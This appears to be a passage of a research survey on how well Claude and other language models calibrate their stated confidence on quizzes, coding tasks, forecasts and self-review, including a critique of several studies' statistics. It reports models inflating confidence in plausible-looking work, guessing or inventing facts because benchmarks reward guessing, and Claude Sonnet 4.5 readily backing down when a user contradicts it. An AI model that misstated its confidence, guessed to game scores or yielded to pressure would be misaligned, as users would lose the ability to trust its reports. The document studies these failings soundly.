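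Across all eleven models, average confidence at the one-year margin was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. At the twenty-year margin, average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

A model that had memorised the life tables could do well on LifeEval without judging anything. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 537 of DeepSeek-R1's 751 responses, but in only three responses from the Claude models combined. Excluding every suspect response barely changed the ECE of any of the three Claude models.

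### Is the hard-easy pattern a statistical artefact?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder or easier.

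Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gets 70% of questions right and can estimate that overall rate, but can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. It gives 70% as its confidence on every question, which matches its overall accuracy. If someone divides the questions into a hard half, where it gets 45% right, and an easy half, where it gets 95% right, it will look 25 points overconfident on the hard half and 25 points underconfident on the easy half.

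So the pattern can arise without any tendency to overstate confidence, and Claude's underconfidence on SAT-EN isn't evidence that it tends to understate it. Users who ask Claude mostly hard questions will still get percentages that are too high.

Regression to the mean is a less complete explanation on LifeEval, because the question states the margin, so any model can see when it has to be right to within one year. The models' slopes also ranged from 0.05 to nearly 1 on the same questions and with similar guesses, so arithmetic alone doesn't make the effect inevitable. DeepSeek-R1, which had the 0.05 slope, probably remembered the tables, but Sonnet 3.7 also had a low slope and showed almost no sign of remembering them.

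### ConfidenceBench and the Brier score

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that developers could not train on them. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- **spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- **high-precision mathematics**, where one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
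- **word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter book
- **unknowable questions**, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Fifteen models answered every question three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, at 0.103.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so two models with the same score may not state their confidence equally well. A model that stated its average accuracy p as its confidence in every answer would score p(1 − p), which is 0.143 at Gemini's accuracy of 82.7% and 0.182 at Opus 4.6's 76.0%. The table shows how much each Claude model improved on this constant-confidence score.

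| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for constant confidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.024 |
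| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.007 |

Opus 4.6's confidence scored about twice as high as Gemini's on this measure, and Sonnet 4's scored slightly below zero. Newer Claude models generally did better, and within each generation the Opus model had a better Brier score than the Sonnet model.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead compare every model with a baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and saying "25%". This is a misleading standard. Opus 4.1 falls short of it at 0.191, yet its percentages were informative. It looks worse than a random guesser because a random guesser who admits to guessing is nearly always predicting failure, which is an easy thing to predict.

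Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Its ECE was 0.069, and average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so its average confidence was probably between 69% and 76%. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to give 25% as their confidence but were right more often than that. Perhaps some of the wrong options were easier to rule out than intended.

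Part of the improvement in the table comes from recognising the type of question. The human tester got 88% of the mathematics questions right, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone with those accuracies who always stated their accuracy for the category as their confidence would score 0.157, even with no idea which individual answers were wrong. Stating their overall average every time would score 0.224. A model would improve less this way on a test where the differences between questions were less obvious.

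The only human tester was a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Two models beat this person's Brier score by 0.002, much less than the variation between the models' own runs. The tester's results are also not quite consistent, since the four category accuracies average 66% but the paper gives 70.5% overall. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about whether Claude is better calibrated than people.

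### Haiku 4.5 in 24,000 trials

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, asked four models 6,000 questions each, with extended thinking on. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.122, but was still overconfident on average, with 86.0% confidence and 75.4% accuracy.

| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 92.6% | 93.7% | 0.03 |
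| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 80.1% | 87.9% | 0.09 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 82.9% | 74.0% | 0.10 |
| TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | 45.9% | 88.2% | 0.43 |

The four separate ECEs average about 0.16. The pooled ECE is lower because underconfidence on HellaSwag cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Haiku 4.5 was slightly more confident on TriviaQA than on MMLU, even though it got less than half the trivia questions right. TriviaQA was the only set without answer options, so its questions are the closest of the four to ordinary ones. Over all the questions, the correlation between Haiku 4.5's confidence and whether it was right was only 0.14.

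Some of these numbers must be wrong. Ghosh and Panday report a standard deviation of 41.0 for Haiku 4.5's confidence and treat it as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to the question. On a scale from 0 to 100, values with a mean of 86.0 can't have a standard deviation above √(86 × 14), or 34.7. The standard deviation reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also too high, at 16.1 when the maximum is about 7. Either the calculation is faulty or some recorded confidence values lie outside the scale.

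The study may also have marked some right answers as wrong. Its main example of overconfidence is Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which supposedly got 6.6% of HellaSwag right. HellaSwag has four options per question, so random guessing would get 25%. A strong model is unlikely to score so far below chance, so the software that reads its answers probably misread many of them. If the same software also missed some of Haiku 4.5's right answers, that model is less overconfident on trivia than it looks.

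Ghosh and Panday compare their results to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at a task tend to overrate themselves most. But three of the four models had average confidence between 95% and 100%. When confidence barely varies between models, the least accurate model has to be the most overconfident.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Developers and researchers often quote calibration error from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4.1% right when the test came out, with a calibration error of 84%. Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 36.2% accuracy, with a calibration error of 47.

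These errors use a different formula from ECE. After grouping answers by confidence, the testers square each gap before averaging and then take the square root:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (accuracy in group − average confidence in group)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so with the same groups the result is never lower than the ECE.

The organisers' method of choosing questions also raises the error. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 1,000 draft questions with 90% confidence would get about 100 wrong. If the organisers kept only those questions, the model would look badly overconfident, with 0% accuracy at 90% confidence. The organisers didn't use later models to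 filter the questions, but those models probably make some of the same mistakes.

Selection can't be the whole explanation, since models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different errors. Two models on Scale's leaderboard got 46.5% and 46.4% of the questions right, but had errors of 20 and 51. HLE questions usually look difficult, and a model can respond by stating lower percentages. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, noticed that the error had fallen sharply in two OpenAI models. Stating lower percentages on every question would also reduce the error, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the models got better at finding their own mistakes.

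Wrong answer keys inflate the error further. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) checked the whole test. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. They then compared models on the original and corrected versions, using only questions without images.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Error, corrected |
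|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 38.8% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |

For both models, the error fell by about as much as accuracy rose. We would expect this if the models' stated confidence stayed about the same and some of their right answers were no longer marked wrong. The correction may slightly favour the models, because Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between models and the answer key as one sign of a faulty question, although experts made the final decision. Even after the correction, an error of 32 is large.

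HLE's creators treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, the confident invention of facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two counterexamples. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error even though it always hallucinates, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the maximum error. The Center for AI Safety also uses HLE miscalibration as one of six tests in a Risk Index that ranks models by safety (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). A model's rank therefore depends partly on its confidence about questions that the organisers picked because models got them wrong.

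### Other tests of recent models

Opus 4.6 did much better in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), where its accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8% and its ECE was 0.027. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.6. Several other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated 99% to 100% confidence on average but got only 56% to 72% of the questions right. The paper suggests that good calibration currently requires either a very large model or special training. The Opus 4.6 result isn't enough to tell which, particularly because Anthropic hasn't published how it trained the model's confidence.

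*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill in gaps in proofs and choose a confidence level instead of a percentage. Claude Opus 4.5 got 41% right, but its ECE was 0.13, close to the best result of 0.12. At its highest confidence level the error was 0.05, so its most confident answers were nearly always right. A model can therefore do badly on a task without being overconfident. According to the paper, the three best-calibrated models "almost certainly" had extra training that tied confidence to correctness, though for Claude this is only a plausible guess.

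The newest Claude models in these tests also had some of the lowest calibration errors. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), models labeled texts and stated their confidence. The median ECE over the tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers had predicted that Jev, a system built to return probabilities along with its decisions, would beat all 19 language models in the comparison, but it beat 16 and lost to these three. Because these figures are medians, errors could still be high on a few tasks, and the uncertainty range for Opus 5 extends to 0.137.

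Results are worse when a model has to search for its evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and models from five other developers as agents that answer questions. The models routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put nearly all its answers in the top band.

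These results may not hold in medicine, where overconfidence could do more harm than in a trivia quiz. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of clinical questions by Testoni and Calixto as evidence that calibration varies considerably between domains. The medical test by Bedi and colleagues measured accuracy, not stated confidence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less accurate on the altered questions, which is a reason to doubt that good calibration on standard exam questions would hold if the format changed.

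### Why the results can't be ranked

The table collects some of the results from this section. The error is ECE except on HLE, where it is the RMS calibration error.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | LifeEval | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | LifeEval | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | LifeEval | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 |
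| Claude Sonnet 4 | HaluEval | 52.1% | 95.7% | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four sets, pooled | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gaps in proofs | 41% | Levels only | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ConfidenceBench | 76.0% | About 69–76% | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *The Illusion of Certainty* | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | HLE, original answers | 39.0% | – | 0.40 |

Sonnet 3.7's error of 0.040 and Opus 4.6's error of 0.069 can't be used to rank the two models' calibration, because they come from different tests. LifeEval asks about one subject and marks each guess against an exact probability, while ConfidenceBench mixes four kinds of question and marks answers right or wrong. Opus 4.6's own three errors differ by a factor of about 15, so the choice of questions can affect the error more than the choice of model. The researchers also used different prompts, allowed different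 amounts of reasoning and grouped the answers differently.

A ranking of the models would vary from test to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench and scored slightly ahead of Opus 4.5 on the proofs, but it was among the most overconfident models in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

Comparisons within a single test are safer, because every model answers the same questions and is marked the same way. On LifeEval, Sonnet 3.7 was far better calibrated than Haiku 3. On ConfidenceBench, the Brier score improved from 0.251 for Sonnet 4 to 0.145 for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.191 for Opus 4.1 to 0.103 for Opus 4.6. Accuracy rose for both Sonnet and Opus, but not by enough to explain the whole improvement, so the later models' percentages had also become more informative.

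## Confidence about tasks, forecasts and second thoughts

Quizzes measure how sure Claude is of an answer it has just given. But people who give Claude a programming job need an estimate of its chance of success before it starts, and perhaps another halfway through, while a forecast requires a probability for a future event. Researchers have tested Claude's percentages in both situations and have also studied how they are affected when Claude reviews its answer.

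### Predicting success before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Claude, GPT and Llama models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, then tried to solve it in a separate conversation. The researchers turned reasoning off because a model could otherwise solve the task in its reasoning before giving an estimate. The estimate is therefore close to P(IK), except that it is about code and the model states it in its reply.

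Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to be better at separating tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't (measured by AUROC). The GPT and Llama models showed neither trend. But the less capable Claude models had a low AUROC, and most Claude models still had a lower one than several of the other models.

### Learning from failed contracts

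In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct submission earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Everything stayed in the conversation as the model moved to the next contract. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences per model.

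Half the contracts were for tasks the model could do and half were for tasks it couldn't, so accepting or declining all of them would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the half it could do and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Profits rose greatly for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, though all models continued to predict success more than half the time. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so the Sonnet results don't apply to Claude models in general.

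The Sonnet models earned more mainly because they became choosier, and only slightly because they got better at telling the tasks apart. Expected profit depends on which contracts a model accepts:

expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of doable tasks accepted − share of impossible tasks accepted)

Suppose a model states 90% for four-fifths of the doable tasks and two-fifths of the impossible ones, and 70% for all the rest. If it accepts whenever its estimate is above 50%, it accepts everything and earns nothing. If it declines the 70% contracts, it earns ½ × (0.8 − 0.4), or 20 cents per contract offered. Its percentages and its AUROC of 0.70 are the same in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from the higher cut-off.

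The Sonnet models' acceptance rates fell much further than their stated confidence did. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, and find that all the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. But the contract data can't distinguish risk aversion from another explanation. A model that declines anything below 75% may weigh a $1 loss three times as heavily as a $1 gain. Or it may have learned that tasks it rates at 75% succeed about half the time, and so discount its estimates when deciding without changing the ones it states.

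The experiment also doesn't establish why the Sonnet models adapted when others didn't. Every model had instructions to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence, and to be more judicious afterwards. The Sonnet models may have followed this advice more closely. Without it, they might have learned less from the same failures.

### Multiplications it expected to get wrong

An informal test by one user found the opposite problem in Claude Opus 4.5. The user asked it to solve 12 multiplications without code or a calculator, ranging from pairs of three-digit numbers to pairs of 14-digit numbers, and to state beforehand how confident it was in each. Its confidence fell from 92% on the first to 15% with six-digit numbers and below 0.5% from eight digits on. It solved the first four and gave up on the rest as impossible.

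The user then told Claude that another copy of it had solved all 12 problems. The user demanded full effort on every one and required Claude to solve each by two methods and resolve any disagreement between them. Claude got all 12 right.

The user's main result was confidence below 1% and accuracy of 100%. However, the listed percentages come from the plain prompt, under which Claude failed on the long multiplications because it didn't finish them. Its confidence there averaged about 19% and it got a third of the problems right, so it was underconfident, but not extremely. A follow-up with ten 15-digit problems gives clearer evidence of underconfidence, since Claude stated 15% confidence and got all ten right.

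This evidence is thin, because the user ran each version of the test only four times, discarded one run as an outlier, and tried only one kind of problem. But it does show a problem with asking Claude whether it can do something. The true answer depends on how much effort and what method the prompt requires, so an estimate can be about right for one prompt and far too low for another. In the contract experiment, by contrast, the model had a single attempt with no written reasoning.

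### Confidence during a coding task

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 longer software tasks, each requiring the model to find and fix a problem in existing code. The model could run up to 70 commands, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, although the researchers had expected its estimates to improve as it became familiar with the task. Each model's AUROC rose in the early steps because it quickly gained confidence on tasks it would solve. Its confidence then rose more slowly on tasks it would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting level. Several Sonnet models recovered some of that loss when asked to reflect on their finished work. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than those without.

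In the contract experiment, the models were told when they failed. Here they saw only their own progress, which can look much the same whether a fix is right or wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a related cause, that agents tend to justify an action they have committed to instead of criticising it. In that study too, stated confidence exceeded the success rate, though it remained useful for ranking.

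In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern on 100 harder tasks. They had one copy of a model do the work and another estimate the chance of success at different points. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of the tasks. The table gives the second copy's estimates.

| What the second copy saw | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
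| The task and the original code | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| A quarter of the work | 58% | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Half of the work | 37% | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Three-quarters of the work | 17% | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| The finished change | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| The finished change, with instructions to look for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Claude's confidence fell steadily during the work, then jumped from 17% to 61% once the change was complete. The fall did not predict failure. If anything, confidence dropped slightly further on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A user who stopped the work whenever Claude became doubtful would have abandoned some tasks that were going to succeed.

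The second copy ranked the tasks better before any work was done than after reading the finished change, although with only 27 successes the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimate beforehand was 45%, with a specific worry about a setting whose exact name the model would have to know. The estimate after reading the change was 82%, but the change failed.

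Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates more accurate. Part of the improvement came from lowering the estimates overall, which helps whenever most tasks fail. But Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 16 points on failed tasks and 8 on successful ones, so the reviewer may also have found real problems. None of these estimates was good. Always guessing the overall success rate of 27% would give a Brier score of 0.20, better than Opus 4.5's best score of 0.26.

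The two studies had opposite results on whether Claude's confidence rises or falls during a task. They used different models, tasks and ways of asking. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an onlooker and told it to consider signs of confusion. An unfinished change may look like a failing one to an onlooker, which would explain the jump in confidence at the end.

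### How newer models rate their work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, had newer models rebuild a program from its documentation and observed behaviour, then score their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests determined the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 overrated itself by 20 points on average, and Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points.

Opus 4.8 was overconfident and Opus 5 was underconfident, but their average self-scores may have been about the same. Opus 4.8 passed about 65% of the tests and overrated itself by about 20 points, so its average self-score must have been around 85. Opus 5 passed about 97% and underrated itself by a little over 10 points, which also puts its average around 85. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. When Opus 5 did badly, its self-score was still far too high. On one program, it and OpenAI's GPT-5.6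 Sol both guessed about 70, but the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

The researchers' work on time estimates shows more clearly how a guess can be right only on average. Opus 4.8 predicted that most of these programs would take it roughly an hour and a half. Its runs averaged 85 minutes, so it seemed well calibrated, but individual runs took from 10 minutes to almost three hours, and its predictions barely correlated with the actual times. GPT-5.5 made similar predictions but finished in 17.5 minutes on average.

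Claude Fable 5.1 did better on a broader set of 222 tasks. Its time predictions rose almost in proportion to the time it actually took. The median prediction was 15 minutes and the actual median was 13, though a typical prediction was still wrong by a factor of 2.6.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when that evidence was buried among other material.

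### Forecasting events

The answers to quiz questions may be in the model's training data, so a model can look calibrated because it is confident about facts it has memorised. Forecasting questions about events after training ends avoid this problem, because the model can't have memorised the outcomes and has to judge how likely they are from what it knows. They also avoid the selection problem of Humanity's Last Exam, because nobody can keep only the questions that models get wrong until the outcomes are known.

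In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on events. All the questions closed in October or November 2025, after the model's knowledge ended in April 2025. The prompt contained only the question and the rules for settling it. The model answered yes or no and gave the probability of "yes".

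Opus 4.5 got 69.3% right, with an ECE of 0.120 and a Brier score of 0.227. About 40% of the events happened, so answering "no" every time would have been right 60% of the time, and a constant forecast of 40% would have scored 0.24. Opus 4.5 was therefore only a little better than someone who knew nothing but the overall rate. (That person would have an advantage, though, because Claude didn't know the rate.)

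The next table merges Nel's ten groups of forecasts into five.

| Opus 4.5's probability of "yes" | Forecasts | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

The forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Events that Opus 4.5 rated very unlikely happened about twice as often as forecast, and nearly a third of those it rated very likely didn't happen. In between, events it rated at 30% and at 50% happened equally often. The 20 most confident "yes" forecasts averaged 94.6%, and six of them were wrong. If the events were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get six or more wrong less than once in a thousand tries.

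Opus 4.5 was by far the best calibrated of the five models. The next best had an expected calibration error of 0.284, and GPT-5.2, which reasoned at length, had 0.395. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

The GPT-5.2 result probably reflects a misunderstanding of the prompt. GPT-5.2 was supposed to give its confidence that the answer was "yes", but it gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions. If the other 299 figures had all meant "yes", about 40% of its answers would have been right, but 65.3% were. It must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in "no". Nel's scoring treats "no, 95% sure" as a 95% forecast that the event would happen.

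Opus 4.5 used the whole scale, so it seems to have followed the instruction much better, though perhaps not perfectly. Counting every forecast above 50% as a "yes" gives an accuracy of 66%, not 69.3%, so its answer and its percentage may have conflicted on a few questions. If so, its true calibration is slightly better than the table shows. It is safest to ignore the comparison with the other models.

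### Reviewing its own reasoning

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested whether checking their work helps reasoning models decide how sure to be. A model first answered a question and gave its confidence. Then, in a new conversation, the same model read the reasoning and gave its confidence that the answer was right. The researchers tried a neutral request, a request to identify flaws, and the flaw-finding request with the original confidence removed.

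Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the best calibrated of the four models before the review. Looking for flaws improved the calibration of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, but it made Claude's calibration worse. The share of Claude's estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, and most of the corresponding decrease was in estimates below 80%.

On one chemistry question, Claude chose the wrong option with 90% confidence. When asked to review its answer, it approved the reasoning and raised its confidence to 95% under all three prompts, including the two that told it to find flaws. In one review, it praised the original answer for noticing a misspelling in the other options, which the original reasoning hadn't mentioned. On the same question, o3-mini chose a different wrong answer with 95% confidence, but lowered its confidence to 75% and 80%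 when asked to find flaws.

A reviewer that reads only the reasoning has no new facts. A model that judged an argument convincing when writing it may well judge it convincing again, and count this as confirmation. The bug-hunting reviewer in Kaddour and colleagues' study could read the rest of the code, which may be why that kind of review helped Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is also a later model than Sonnet 3.7, so Sonnet 3.7's problem may not have lasted.

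Longer thinking alone doesn't explain why review hurt Sonnet 3.7. On questions it got wrong at every reasoning setting, moving from low to high reasoning raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by only 2 points, compared with 7 for o3-mini. Asking Sonnet 3.7 for five guesses instead of one made it less accurate and less well calibrated, although a similar request had helped Claude 2 on science questions.

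### When confidence moves without new evidence

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 a question and then sent four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. The model's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points over the five turns. Almost all of the change came from open-ended questions, where confidence fell from about 87% to 78%, while on factual questions it stayed the same. Confidence hardly changed when Harshavardhan instead asked the same question in five fresh conversations.

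The paper's sample was only 15 questions, five of them open-ended. Its confidence figures come from a follow-up that appeared just once per conversation, so it is unclear how the paper measured confidence at both the start and the end.

Its calibration results are harder to accept. Sonnet 4.6's ECE varied between 0.08 and 0.35 from one turn to the next, mostly because of open-ended questions that have no single correct answer. In the fresh conversations, ECE fell from 0.292 on the first repeat to 0.055 on the second, which the paper describes as natural improvement. But Claude remembers nothing between fresh conversations, so the second repeat is the same test as the first, and the fall must come from chance or from the scoring.

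A user's disagreement can affect Claude more than a request for detail. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but was extremely prone to backing down when flatly contradicted. So if Claude says it is "90% sure" and the user objects to test it, the user may learn more about how Claude handles objections than about whether the answer is right.

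The wording of a request can change the estimate just as much. In the multiplication test, Opus 4.5 put its chance of multiplying two nine-digit numbers at 0.1% when the user only asked for an estimate, and at 15% to 25% when the user added "Now prove it."

Estimates should change when evidence arrives, but not in a predictable direction. A set of tasks has one success rate, so if Claude's estimates are calibrated at every stage, their average over the whole set has to stay the same, even as individual estimates change. Opus 4.5's averages of 58%, 37% and 17% on the same 100 tasks can't all be right, which is clear even without knowing that the true rate was 27%. The same check works when the answers aren't known, as with forecasts of future events.

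A percentage from Claude therefore applies only to the prompt and stage of work for which it was given. Users can help calibrate such percentages by asking for them in the same words and at the same point each time, recording the outcomes, and using that record to correct new percentages. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a simple correction of this kind cut the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished work from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. The correction couldn't improve the ranking, so users would still be unable to tell most of the failures from the successes.

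## When Claude answers and when it says it does not know

Claude also reveals something about its confidence by choosing whether to answer. If it names the year one composer died and says it doesn't know the year for another, it was presumably more confident about the first, although it gave no percentage for either. The more serious a mistake would be, the more confident Claude should be before it answers.

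### The break-even confidence

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If an answer has a chance p of being right:

expected score for answering = p − c × (1 − p) = p × (1 + c) − c

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when:

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and saying "I don't know" earns 0. If c is 0, Claude should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. It should answer only when that chance is above 50% if c is 1, and above 75% if c is 3. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 points when c is 1 (0.6 − 0.4), but loses an average of 0.6 points when c is 3 (0.6 − 3 × 0.4).

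The rule can also be used to estimate a model's confidence from whether it answers. If a model answers a question when c is 1 but declines it when c is 3, its confidence is probably between 50% and 75%, as long as it is trying to get the best score. Testing more penalties would narrow the range. This could be useful with Claude, whose token probabilities outsiders can't see.

A model can follow the rule and still lose points if it is overconfident. If it is 80% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer when c is 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points each time. A wrong answer can therefore come from overconfidence or from a willingness to guess, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

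### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that models guess when unsure partly because the usual tests give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. Under this scoring, abstaining never scores higher than guessing, however unsure the model is.

The paper looks at ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit but may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

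Two models might know the same 60 answers out of 100. On the other 40 questions, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put the guesser first, with 70% against 60%. If each wrong answer lost one point (c = 1), the guesser would score 40 and the other model would still score 60. With c = 3, the guesser would score −20.

A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their accuracy will tend to pick one that guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Rewarding correct final answers during training also favors guessing, which may be why AbstentionBench found that reasoning models abstained less. This reasoning shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, invented a paper by Andrej Karpathy because his name was familiar, and it could have learned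 to rely on familiarity even under a different scoring rule.

Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't reliably prevent guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", adding "If you know, just say the number with no commentary." The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did no better, with answers as high as seven. "If you know" allows a model to decline, but it doesn't specify how confident the model must be to answer.

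To fix this, the paper proposes stating the confidence threshold in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and that it will lose t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its formula.) Some human exams also penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

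When a question states the threshold, one model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". Without a stated threshold, a bold model does best under small penalties and a cautious one under large penalties, so neither is better in general. Researchers can test behavioral calibration by comparing a model's rates of right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking it for a percentage.

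They also want developers to add confidence thresholds to the established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the main leaderboards kept rewarding guesses. They acknowledge that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out some useful replies. For example, a model that would only be guessing at someone's exact birthday might still know that the birthday is in autumn.

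### Anthropic's closed-book tests

Anthropic tests Claude's factual knowledge with "closed-book" questions, which the model has to answer without web search or other tools. The tests include 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people; SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions; and AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

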